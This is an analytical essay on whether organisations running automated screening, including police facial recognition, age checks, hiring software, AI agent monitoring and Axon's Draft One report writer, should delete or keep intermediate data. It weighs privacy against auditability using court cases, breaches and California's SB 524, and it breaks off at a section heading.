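# Deleting or keeping the data behind automated screening: what each does to safety and to audit

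## What automated screening produces and what is thrown away

Automated screening is the use of software to examine many people, items or messages and single out a few for action. Police forces use it to look for wanted people in crowds, social media companies to find posts that break their rules, employers to sort job applications, and AI companies to check conversations with their models for misuse. Organisations usually throw away most of what the software produces along the way.

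Deleting data protects the people being screened, but it can also destroy the evidence needed to find out whether the system makes mistakes, whether it makes more of them with some groups than with others, and whether its operators misuse it. A single check creates several kinds of data, some of which last a fraction of a second while others stay on file, though people arguing about deletion tend to treat them all as one thing. The differences are easiest to see by following one case from start to finish.

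### A face passing a police camera

Live facial recognition software compares faces in a live video feed with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. The judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), which rejected a legal challenge to the policy of London's Metropolitan Police on the technology, describes how the force uses it.

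The software first converts each watchlist image into a biometric template, a set of numbers that represents the features of a face. When a woman walks into the zone of recognition, the area where the camera can get a usable picture, the system holds footage of her. If the picture is good enough, the software also makes a template of her face and searches the watchlist with that template, not the picture. Current systems typically need 20 to 100 pixels between the eyes, according to British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026). A stored photograph stays useful for longer than a stored template because each algorithm has its own template format, and a force that changes algorithm has to make new templates from the original images.

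Next the software compares her template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike two faces are. A score above a threshold the force has chosen in advance triggers an alert. The scale varies between products. The Metropolitan Police's public list, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), repeatedly gives a threshold of 0.64, while the threshold is 55 in the main results of the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of one supplier's software. A score therefore means little to anyone who doesn't know the product and the setting.

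If her score stays below the threshold, the software treats her as a non-match and deletes her template at once, and staff watching the feed see her face only as a blur. If the score is above it, an officer compares the camera image with the watchlist image and decides whether the match is plausible and whether to approach her. The alert creates new data: the pair of images, the score, the time, the officer's judgement and, if there was a stop, its outcome.

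Retention periods vary by type of data. British Transport Police delete the biometric data from an alert within 24 hours of the deployment, with exceptions for criminal investigations and complaints. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at UK ports, set the same limit for all personal data from an alert. The Metropolitan Police deletes its watchlist within 24 hours and its camera footage within 31 days.

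The system deletes the template of a person who triggers no alert, but video of them may be kept for a month. British Transport Police can keep footage for longer to test the system on realistic material, which suggests that software could still analyse the faces in it. The Home Office avoids this problem by not using CCTV in its deployments.

The records that remain after deletion are mostly counts. On 18 March 2026 the Metropolitan Police put its cameras on the High Road in Wood Green, north London, with a watchlist of 17,338. The public entry for that day lists an estimated 31,360 faces scanned, 22 alerts and 10 arrests. Officers confirmed 19 of the alerts as correct and 2 as wrong, and left one unconfirmed. The entry contains no names, images or scores.

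### Posts, job applications and AI agents

Intermediate data is what a system produces between the input and the final decision. In face screening, it is the template and the score. Other kinds of screening also produce intermediate data, some of it much larger.

On a social media platform, a classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories, scores each post for every rule it might break, such as those against harassment or incitement. The platform may also compute a digital fingerprint of any image and compare it with fingerprints of known illegal material. Above some threshold, the platform removes the post or sends it to a human moderator, who makes a decision and perhaps writes a note. The scores, the fingerprint and the moderator's working notes are intermediate data, and how long they last depends on the company and the law where it operates. Unlike in the police case,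 where non-matches are deleted, the platform removes flagged posts from view and leaves posts that trigger no alert online.

Software that screens job applications extracts fields from each CV (employers, dates, qualifications), scores them against the job description and ranks the candidates. A recruiter may look only at the top of the list. The intermediate data is the extracted fields, the score, the rank and any summary the software wrote. If the software misread a date and turned a three-year job into a three-month one, the CV would still look fine to anyone who checked it afterwards. The mistake would be visible only in the extracted fields, if the employer or its supplier still had them.

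An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. An agent asked to find and pay an overdue invoice might search a mailbox, open attachments, reason in writing about which invoice is meant, then draft and submit a payment. The trace is the step-by-step record of these inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. A second program may read the trace as it grows and raise an alert if, for example, the agent tries to pay an account that is not on the invoice. The trace could run to hundreds of pages even if the final output is a single line confirming payment. Whether any of this is kept depends on the customer's settings and contract. Some business customers have zero data retention, a term under which the AI provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request.

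### Counting the errors

A false positive is an alert on a case that should not have produced one. A false negative is a case that should have produced an alert and did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 40 of them are on the watchlist.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not on the watchlist | 20 | 99,940 | 99,960 |
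| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Of the 50 alerts, 20 (40%) are wrong. The 20 people wrongly flagged are 0.02%, or about 1 in 5,000, of the 99,960 people who are not on the watchlist. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the 40% figure, while 0.02% is the chance that the software wrongly flags a passer-by who is not on the list.

The share of alerts that are wrong can also change while an innocent person's risk of being flagged stays the same. If only 4 wanted people walk past instead of 40, and the same software catches 3 of them, it still flags about 20 innocent people. Now 20 of 23 alerts are wrong, or 87%, because there were fewer wanted people to find.

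Because the two measures differ so much, each side of an argument can pick the one that suits it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch made this point with a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The error rate was 0.081% as a share of faces scanned, the measure the police prefer, and 87.5% as a share of alerts. Both figures were far lower for the 2026 deployment in Wood Green, at about 0.006% and 9% if the unconfirmed alert was correct, but the gap between the measures remained.

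The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police forces, suggests that false alerts should number less than 1 in 1,000 of the people who pass. (The National Physical Laboratory divides by the people who are not on the watchlist, but that is nearly everyone, so the rate is almost the same.) In the example above, a force just under this limit would get about 100 false alerts and 30 correct ones, so about three in four of its alerts would be wrong.

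Error rates also depend on the threshold and the watchlist size, and a rate quoted without both is close to meaningless. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. When the false positive rate is small, the National Physical Laboratory treats it as proportional to the length of the watchlist, so a list ten times as long should produce about ten times as many false alerts at the same threshold.

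Plain "accuracy", the share of all cases the system gets right, is an even worse guide. Software that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.96% of the people in the table. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives a similar example in which 90% of incoming email is spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is then 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through.

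A real police force could not fill in the whole table. It knows its alerts and has an estimate of how many faces the cameras saw. But it can't separate the 10 wanted people the software missed from the 99,940 people it was right to ignore, because both groups look the same in the "no alert" column. Police estimate the miss rate by putting volunteers on a special watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

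Which error harms people most depends on the setting. In policing, the person with an obvious grievance is the false positive, someone stopped in the street because the software mistook them for someone else. In hiring, it's the false negative, a suitable applicant whom the employer's software didn't select for interview. That applicant is a non-match, so deleting non-matches, which protects passers-by in a police deployment, would in hiring erase the record of the person most likely to complain.

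### Records of the screened, the system and the operator

Distinguishing three kinds of record clarifies much of the dispute. Subject data is data about the people or content being screened, such as the footage, the template, the CV or the conversation. A system record covers the tool's settings and behaviour, including its version, its threshold, how many cases it examined and how many it flagged. An operator record shows who used the tool, when and on what authority, and what they did next.

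The Home Office procedures largely separate the record of how the system and its operators performed from the personal data behind the alerts. The operator's log should include an assessment of each alert, the decision on whether to approach the person, and the outcome. The evaluation after each deployment has to give the threshold, the number of faces good enough to search, and the numbers of true and false alerts. Personal data from the alerts is deleted within a day. An inspector a month later could therefore find out how often officers overrode the software, but could not compare the two faces in an alert to judge whether the officers were right.

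These kinds of record sometimes overlap. A log entry showing that an officer dismissed an alert at 14:02 is an operator record, but with the image attached it is also subject data. British Transport Police keep a register that gives the date and place of each deployment and breaks its alerts down by perceived age range, sex and race. If a deployment had only one false alert, the figures for that alert describe one person. Operator records are also personal data about the operators, who have their own privacy interests. In an AI agent's trace, a single entry can combine several kinds of record, such as one that shows which tool the agent used and quotes a customer's email in full.

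An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone can check them later. British Transport Police, for instance, keep a log of every action users take on their screening system during a deployment. An audit log may contain only system and operator records, or it may also contain a lot of subject data, so a demand for "logging" doesn't specify what the log should contain.

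A retention period is how long an organisation keeps data before deleting it. In one deployment, it may delete a non-matching template almost immediately but keep the watchlist for 24 hours, footage for 31 days, and the log for longer.

Data minimisation is the legal principle that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. What it needs depends on that purpose. If the purpose is to find wanted people, a non-match's template has no further use after the comparison, but if the purpose includes checking that the system works equally well for everyone, some of that data is arguably still necessary. European data protection law has a separate principle, storage limitation, for how long data may be kept, but people often use "minimisation" for both.

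### Three positions

Supporters of deletion argue that nobody can steal, leak or repurpose data that no longer exists, so an organisation should delete it as soon as the check is over. Supporters of keeping it argue that a person cannot challenge a decision, and an auditor cannot test it, without the data behind it. A third group would delete the subject data but keep the system and operator records, so that scrutiny falls on the people who run the screening rather than the people screened.

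Part of the disagreement is about facts. Can anyone measure error and bias after the non-matches are deleted? Can an AI company catch misuse without keeping conversations? How much must an agent's log contain for someone else to reconstruct what the agent did? What do courts, researchers and users lose when a platform deletes both a post and the record of why it was taken down? Other questions are legal, since the same organisation can have a duty to delete and a duty to keep. Cryptography or secure hardware might let an auditor verify records without reading them, which would ease the conflict if it worked.

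## The case for deleting: data that is not kept cannot be stolen or reused

Most people whom a screening system checks are of no interest to its operator. The Metropolitan Police scanned an estimated 31,360 faces in Wood Green, and only 22 produced an alert. Once the software had compared the other faces with the watchlist, they were no longer needed for the search. Supporters of deletion argue that a record of these people can then do little except harm. Passwords, encryption and access rules reduce the danger, but whereas deletion has to work only once, these protections have to keep working for as long as the file exists, perhaps under a later manager or government with different ideas about how to use it.

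The strictest version of this position is to avoid collecting the data at all. The chat platform Discord offers an age check in which software on the user's device estimates their age from their face. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, the scan never leaves the device and the company receives only an age group. Police cameras can't work this way because the police have to make the template on their own equipment. The closest they can get is to delete it as soon as the comparison is over. Looser versions allow data to be kept for a short fixed period, like British Transport Police's 24-hour limit for alerts.

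Supporters want deletion to prevent four harms: theft, reuse for a new purpose, legally compelled disclosure, and the deterrent effect on people who know they are on file. The evidence is much better for theft and reuse than for the other two.

### Theft

In September 2025 intruders stole data about Discord users who had contacted customer support. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) attributes the theft to a break-in at 5CA, its customer support contractor, and says the intruders may have accessed photographs of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. They may also have taken names, email addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards. Discord said they wanted a ransom. The hackers, however, claimed to have more than 2 million photographs of identity documents, according to SecurityWeek's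 *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

Discord had told users that "the scan of your ID is deleted upon verification", Biometric Update reports. But Computing's *Discord breach sparks privacy fears as proof-of-age IDs leak through third-party provider* describes a second way that the company received documents. When the automated check failed, users could contact the trust and safety team, whose staff reviewed identity documents by hand. The exposed photographs came from these appeals. Discord may well have deleted scans from the automated check as promised while other documents built up elsewhere.

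The users who lost most were therefore the ones who had disputed a result. This is awkward for supporters of deletion, since a reviewer has to see evidence to decide an appeal. They answer that the reviewer needs the document only until the appeal is decided. According to Biometric Update, none of the authorities behind the age-check rules in the UK and elsewhere required or recommended storing the documents, so Discord and its supplier can't easily blame the regulators.

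Some simple arithmetic shows how much the retention period matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 200 identity documents a day. If it keeps each one for a year, a thief who breaks in finds about 73,000 of them. If it keeps each one for a week, the thief finds 1,400. A thief who stays undetected can also copy new documents as they arrive, so the total loss is roughly

documents received per day × (days each one is kept + days the thief stays).

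In a ten-day intrusion, a thief could take about 75,000 documents under the one-year rule and 3,400 under the one-week rule. Even if the platform deleted every document within the hour, the thief would still take about 2,000. Deletion therefore cannot prevent theft entirely, but it can limit the loss to what passes through the system during the break-in, which is a large improvement. Only a check that never sends the document anywhere does better.

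Discord has stopped working with the support company, and it says in its FAQ that its age-check suppliers accept contractual limits on their use of data and strict deletion requirements. But Fortune (2026) reported that in a later test with another supplier, the information users submitted could stay on file for up to seven days, as under the one-week rule in the example above.

### Reuse for a new purpose

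Data that an organisation already holds is easy to reuse, and the people it describes rarely get a say. The best-documented British case concerns custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. Forces share these through the Police National Database. A photograph in an ordinary file is useful mainly to someone who already knows whose file to open. With facial recognition, an officer can instead compare a picture of a stranger against the whole collection.

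This is retrospective facial recognition, which works on stored images rather than on a live feed. An officer submits a picture, perhaps a still from a shop's CCTV, and the software returns a list of possible matches. Police in the UK ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software. (A possible match may be the wrong person, so the 74% says nothing about accuracy.)

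Wilding and Milmo found in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that many of the people whose faces the software searches were never charged with anything. One man told the Guardian that his photograph was on the system only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the picture, which later drew him into a burglary investigation by Thames Valley Police. Better software might have prevented this, but deleting the photograph in 2021 would have prevented it regardless of how good the software was.

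Police chiefs see the reuse as a success and claim that retrospective searching has "immense potential", Wilding and Milmo report. If the police deleted the photographs of people who were never convicted, they could still search everyone else's. They would lose the correct matches that come only from the deleted photographs, since some unconvicted people do go on to commit offences. The number of those matches would be a better measure of the value of keeping the photographs than the total number of searches.

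### Disclosure under compulsion

Even a company that declines to sell its customers' data has to comply with a valid court order. But it can hand over only what it has, which is why some people would rather it had nothing. Another danger is that companies will collect data because they expect someone to demand it one day.

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) found signs of this. The Australian government commissioned the trial to find out whether online services could check ages without compromising people's privacy and security. It covered 48 providers, whose products included document checks, facial age estimation and parental controls. The team assessed how close each technology was to being usable, compared providers' written statements about their products with what the products could do, and ran field trials in schools. Because the aim was to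 test whether the technologies work in general, the team did not put every product through identical tests and published no ranking.

The results on privacy were mostly favourable. The team reported robust and secure handling of data, and thought that providers who only checked ages kept more clearly to the purpose users had agreed to than the websites that relied on those checks. But some providers were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace the steps a person had taken to verify their age. No regulator had given specific guidance on this, and the providers were apparently guessing at what an investigator might want. The team called the evidence concerning and warned that this could lead to unnecessary and disproportionate retention of data, with a higher risk of privacy breaches.

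This is only indirect evidence of compelled disclosure. The trial found that companies were preparing for demands, but not that anyone had made one. The finding also covers only "some providers", so it doesn't show how common the practice is. It does suggest a simple remedy, which is for regulators to tell companies plainly what they do not need to keep.

Some demands for the data would be legitimate. A coroner investigating a child's death might have a very good reason to ask how the child got past an age check. Deletion blocks that request as surely as it blocks a speculative search, and anyone who favours it has to accept both results.

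### The effect of being on file

People who think they are being recorded may avoid things they have every right to do, such as joining a protest. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch and one of the two claimants in the case against the Metropolitan Police, often attends or organises protests and raised the possible use of live facial recognition at them. Her concern is plausible, because the force's policy allows it to use the cameras at public events where it has intelligence of a likely threat to public safety, and it used them at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025.

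British police kept an "extremism database" that recorded a man named Catt taking part in demonstrations. Some of these involved serious disorder, but he took no part in it. He lost in the UK Supreme Court but later won at the European Court of Human Rights, which held that the interference with his private life was disproportionate. The ruling supports the view that being on file can be a wrong in itself. The argument about deterrence, however, depends on how many people stay away from demonstrations because of police records, and the ruling is not evidence of that number.

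Deletion is also a weaker remedy here than it is for theft. Deleting a template stops a thief from stealing it even if nobody knows about the deletion, but a protester who walks past a camera feels less watched only if she has heard about the deletion and believes it happens. She can't see from the pavement whether the data has been deleted.

### How courts have treated immediate deletion

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to respect for private life. A court applying it decides whether the authorities have interfered with that right, whether clear enough rules govern the interference, and whether the interference is proportionate to its purpose. Immediate deletion has affected courts' decisions about the rules and proportionality, but not about whether there was an interference.

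The leading British case before 2026 was *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, about the same technology. In 2019 the High Court held that scanning a face interferes with private life, even if the system discards the data within moments. The software extracts biometric data that identifies the person and compares it with a list, whereas merely photographing someone in a public place would not interfere with private life. The court judged the interference very limited because no officer could see the claimant's information and the system kept none of it.

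The Court of Appeal ruled against the South Wales force in 2020, mainly because its policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. But the court approved of how the force deleted data, calling the automatic and almost instant deletion of non-matches "crucial" and indicating that a force's policy should require it. It also called the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist negligible, and said that this effect did not carry more weight because the cameras had scanned many other people too.

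The 2026 case against the Metropolitan Police built on that ruling. Officers stopped the other claimant, a community worker named Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge station in February 2024 after the software matched him with a watchlist image of his brother. They doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The force revised its policy that September. Thompson and Carlo argued that the new version still gave officers too much freedom, particularly over where to use the cameras. They accepted that the technology could be lawful in some circumstances and did not argue that its use was disproportionate.

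Deletion helped the force by reducing how detailed its policy had to be. The more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the rules that authorise it must be. Holgate and Farbey took into account that the police collect nothing in advance about people who aren't on a watchlist, and delete almost at once the images of those who don't match. This makes the system less intrusive, so the policy could pass with less detailed rules than, say, secret surveillance would need. The lack of a time limit can also count against a law. The judges cite *Rotaru v Romania*, a 2000 case about secret intelligence files, in which the European Court of Human Rights found the Romanian law too vague, partly because it set no limit on how long the service could keep its information.

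Deletion protects the passer-by, but it also makes scanning her easier for the police to justify, which is a drawback for opponents of facial recognition. If the effect on one person is negligible, and does not become weightier when more people are scanned, then a force that deletes non-matches can scan a million people about as lawfully as a hundred. That seems right for theft and reuse, because a million deleted templates are no more use to a thief than one. It is less convincing for deterrence, where the worry was always about the effect on a crowd or a whole neighbourhood. Holgate and Farbey also declined to consider what might follow from permanent cameras, such as those recently installed in Croydon, or from linking the software to existing CCTV, because they thought it would be speculation.

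Nor does deletion do anything for someone in Thompson's position. It covers people who trigger no alert, and he triggered one.

### Checking that the data has gone

The judges described immediate deletion as a fact, and neither side disputed it, so the case did not test whether the Metropolitan Police's system deletes what the policy says it does. There is no particular reason to doubt that it does. But the whole argument for deletion depends on such promises being kept, and the history of custody photographs shows that they can be badly broken.

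In 2012 the High Court held that the police were keeping these photographs unlawfully because they treated unconvicted people the same as convicted people. Five years later a government review concluded that unconvicted people should have a right to apply for deletion. A minister told a UK parliamentary committee that there would be a presumption in favour of deletion, but the police could refuse for an exceptional reason, such as a continuing risk to the public. Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, warned in March 2017 that the process would be complex.

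It doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that a later commissioner, Tony Eastaugh, found forces still held millions of images of people never charged with a crime. He warned that police could still use them for facial recognition. Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they’re cleared* quotes a letter in which the National Police Chiefs' Council told forces that keeping the images posed "a significant risk", both of litigation and to police legitimacy.

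His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026, 14 years after the High Court's ruling. Its inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and saw this as a risk to public confidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had also said in a 2026 report on police use of the technology that forces needed to improve in several areas, including by not keeping images for retrospective searches too long, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

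A police promise to delete data deserves much more confidence if deletion happens without anyone having to act. In live facial recognition, the software deletes a non-matching template automatically, and somebody would have to change the system to keep it. Under the 2017 arrangements, a custody photograph stayed on file unless the person in it learned of the right to apply for deletion, applied and got the police to agree. Liberty Investigates quotes a warning that people may assume the police dispose of their information when a case comes to nothing, without realising that the police have already shared it.

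Even automatic deletion needs checking, and it is hard to confirm. An inspector can prove a failure by finding a photograph that should have been deleted, but finding nothing shows only that the photograph isn't where she looked. There may be a copy in a backup, with a supplier or at another force. An auditor who tested Discord's ordinary age check in the summer of 2025 might have seen it delete every scan as promised, without thinking to ask about the support company. The Australian trial had a similar limit. Its favourable view of data handling drew on providers' own privacy policies and practice statements, and the team said it could not examine safeguards deeply enough to clear all 48 participants.

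An inspector can check deletion by counting. If a system's log shows that it made 10,000 templates in a day and 10 of them led to alerts, it should also show 9,990 immediate deletions, and the inspector can confirm this without seeing any faces. Counting won't reveal a copy that bypassed the log, which is one reason for interest in cryptographic proof of deletion. Counting also works less well for custody photographs, where the rule depends on what happened to the person. An inspector can tell that a photograph should have been deleted only if someone kept a record showing that the police never charged the person or that a court acquitted them.

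Even a policy of deletion needs some records, and someone with the power to inspect them. For the police, that may be the new independent watchdog announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which would oversee how forces use this and future technologies. It would have to deal with missing records as well as records kept too long. The inspectors who found photographs that forces should have deleted also found that officers did not always log their use of retrospective facial recognition. CaraComp points out that a person could therefore become a suspect without any record of why.

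## The case for keeping: a decision without a record cannot be challenged

People who want organisations to keep screening records argue that the records are needed to challenge mistakes. The best evidence that the system or its operator got a case wrong is usually the intermediate data, such as the two faces compared, the score, or the date that the software misread. If the organisation has deleted that data, the person challenging the decision has to dispute the organisation's own account without it. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California Senate press release for a bill on AI-written police reports that "due process requires transparency" and that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

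The argument for keeping the data is that it helps people who were wrongly flagged, auditors looking for a pattern, and investigators who arrive after an incident.

A person who is wrongly flagged needs the full record of their own case. Shaun Thompson, whom the software confused with his brother, would want both images, the score, the threshold and the officers' account of what they did next. Under a 24-hour retention limit like British Transport Police's, that record may be gone before someone who takes a week to find a solicitor can complain.

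An auditor can do little with one case. She needs hundreds or thousands, including cases in which the system did nothing, and she must be able to compare groups. She usually doesn't need names, but she does need age, sex or race if she is testing for bias.

An investigator needs the order of events: which version of the software was running, who changed a setting, and what the system had produced before anyone stepped in. Nobody knows in advance which day will matter, so the organisation has to keep records continuously. This is why some laws require logging and investigators of incidents involving AI agents depend heavily on traces.

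### A police report with two authors

The most disputed recent example is Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio. Its maker, the American company Axon, also sells the cameras and Taser stun guns. Draft One doesn't screen anyone, but its drafts are intermediate data, like face templates, and prosecutors rely on the finished reports when they decide whom to charge.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads and the software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. He chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. He can also type or speak extra details for the software to include. The software then writes a narrative, with bracketed gaps for things that nobody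 said aloud. The officer edits it and types his name under a statement that it is accurate and that he is willing to testify to it. He then submits the report through Axon's own records system or copies the text into another one.

Departments can switch on safeguards to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer has to remove. Another requires the officer to change a minimum of 10% to 40% of the words. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer can meet the minimum without correcting anything.

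The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, investigated Axon's Draft One using the company's manuals and public records from dozens of police agencies. It reported in July 2025 that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once the officer had copied the text and closed the window, the draft was gone, and there was no record, other than the officer's memory, of which sentences the software had written.

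Suppose a report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture. Draft One works from sound alone, so either the officer saw the gesture and added it or the software guessed. The defence would want to know which. EFF gives another example: people often say "yeah" just to show they are listening, but software could turn it into agreement, or even a confession.

Plausible mistakes are more dangerous than ridiculous ones. Cushing (2026), in *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, describes an AI-written report from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog, which any reader would catch. *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes an AI note-taker that recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. A busy doctor could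 easily have signed that note without noticing the error.

Draft One did have an audit log, which in 2025 showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. According to the current guide, it also identifies the recordings used, the incident type and charge level the officer entered, and whether the officer added details. This can expose some misuse. For example, Draft One blocks drafts about felonies or arrests by default, although departments can lift the restriction. If an officer relabels a blocked incident to get a draft, a supervisor can see both attempts. But the log does not include any of the draft's text.

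In 2025 it was hard even to find out which reports the software had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a sentence in each report disclosing the use of AI, so staff could search for "draft one", and they found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, an Axon representative exported the data for them and said the company tracked such reports internally. Axon has since given departments usage reports covering all their officers, so this criticism is largely out of date.

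### Axon's reasons for not keeping drafts

EFF quotes an Axon product manager telling a roundtable that the company didn't store the original draft because it wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Disclosure means handing over evidence to the defence. Supporters of keeping records find this reason damning, since the evidence that causes trouble for a prosecutor may be what clears a defendant. A more respectable worry is that a defence lawyer could present the software's mistake as the officer's first account and the officer's correction as a change of story. But a rule about how courts treat drafts would solve that problem without requiring anyone to destroy them.

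The product manager also said that customers needn't worry about "extra copies floating around". Similarly, according to the user guide, when a department uses another company's records system, Axon keeps the draft out of the cloud so that no report sits outside that system. This is the usual argument for deletion, and it has some force. But Axon's evidence system already holds the recording and its transcript, which contain most of the same personal information. Deleting the draft therefore protects the people in it only slightly, while removing the best evidence of how the software performed. The privacy argument is stronger if a department deletes its recordings long before its reports, because the draft is then another surviving account of what people said.

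Another Axon executive compared Draft One to a word processor, pointing out that nobody makes an officer save every version of a report he types himself. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors. EFF's argument is stronger, because an officer can explain in court why he rewrote his own sentence, but nobody can cross-examine the software. Running the recording through Draft One again would not reliably reproduce the original draft, since Axon may have updated the product, the same audio may not produce the same text twice, and the officer's extra details would be missing.

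Axon itself compares draft and final reports to improve its product. Its *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which an AI model summarises the changes an officer makes to the draft. Departments can withdraw from the programme, and Axon may keep the summaries for up to seven years. It removes personal details first, which is good for privacy but makes the summaries much less useful to an outside auditor. In Axon's worked example, the filter removes the word "black" from a suspect's description, so nobody could use such text to check whether the software makes more mistakes in reports about black people.

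An outside auditor might also look for errors that favor the company. In the American Civil Liberties Union article *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that firms selling several police products have an interest in what reports say about those products, and could train their AI to omit a product or make it look good. The argument is based on incentives and does not show that any firm has done this. An auditor could test for it by comparing first drafts with recordings of incidents in which officers fired a Taser, but only if somebody had kept the drafts.

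### California requires the first draft

In October 2025 California passed SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, requires a report written fully or partly by AI to disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to verify the facts. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail identifying who used the AI and which footage it was given. The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which largely addresses the more reasonable form of Axon's concern about disclosure.

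The public defenders who sponsored the bill argued that prosecutors usually file cases based on police reports alone. A police union, the Peace Officers Research Association of California, objected that the label would stigmatise officers' work and that storage and administration would cost too much. It also objected that spell-checkers might count as AI and that honest record-keeping mistakes could look like misconduct.

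The point about spell-checkers is weak, because the law covers only systems that draft a narrative from recordings or from an officer's dictation. Storage is cheap, since an 800-word draft takes up about 5 kilobytes and 100,000 of them would fit into half a gigabyte. Staff time is a more realistic concern. The union's objection about stigma is stronger, since the label is the same whether the AI wrote one paragraph or the whole report. But an officer who rewrote nearly everything can prove it only if the draft survives. The draft can also protect an honest officer against an accusation of lying, by showing that a false sentence came from the software. A later EFF article pointed out that without the draft, a dishonest officer whose testimony contradicts his report can blame the AI, and it is hard to prove him wrong.

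The California Legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. An early version would have required agencies to keep every draft, and a July 2025 version would have required a record of who made each change. The final law requires neither. A lawyer can compare the first draft with the signed report to see what changed overall, but not whether the officer or a supervisor changed it.

The public defenders told the committee that Draft One could already do everything the bill required if its settings were adjusted. EFF said the product could not comply, and was right about the drafts. In December 2025 Axon released a feature for keeping them, which it said in its release notes was required by new legislation (Axon, 2025). The feature is available only to American police and is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. The table shows what a department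 can consult later, according to the May 2026 guide.

| | Draft retention off | Draft retention on |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | Yes, until the department deletes them | Yes, until the department deletes them |
| Log of who requested a draft, and from which recordings | Yes | Yes |
| First draft by the software | No | Yes |
| Details the officer typed or spoke to the software | Only that he added some | Only that he added some |
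| Versions between first draft and final report | No | No |
| Final report | Yes | Yes |

California's law defines a first draft as text produced "solely" by AI, but Draft One incorporates the officer's notes into its draft and doesn't store them. If the draft mentions a knife and nobody on the recording does, the software may have invented it or the officer may have typed it in. Even with retention switched on, an investigator would have to rely on the officer to say which happened.

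Kept drafts would also help show whether the product works. The only randomised trial of whether AI shortens report writing, cited by the California committee, found no measurable difference, while EFF found that some departments claim real time savings. An officer might save time because the draft was good or because he barely read it, and a supervisor could get a fair idea of which by comparing drafts with signed reports.

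*Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, a guide for police leaders (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), concludes that California's record-keeping rules strengthen supervision and the integrity of evidence. Other places have asked for less. Utah requires a disclaimer and a check by the officer, which helps an auditor find the reports but doesn't show what the software wrote. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, and the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In November 2026, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses to accept AI-assisted narratives.

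### A claimant who could not learn whether police had scanned him

The argument for keeping records is strong for Draft One, because the draft holds little about the public that the police don't already have. It is much weaker for scanning passers-by, as the *Bridges* case shows.

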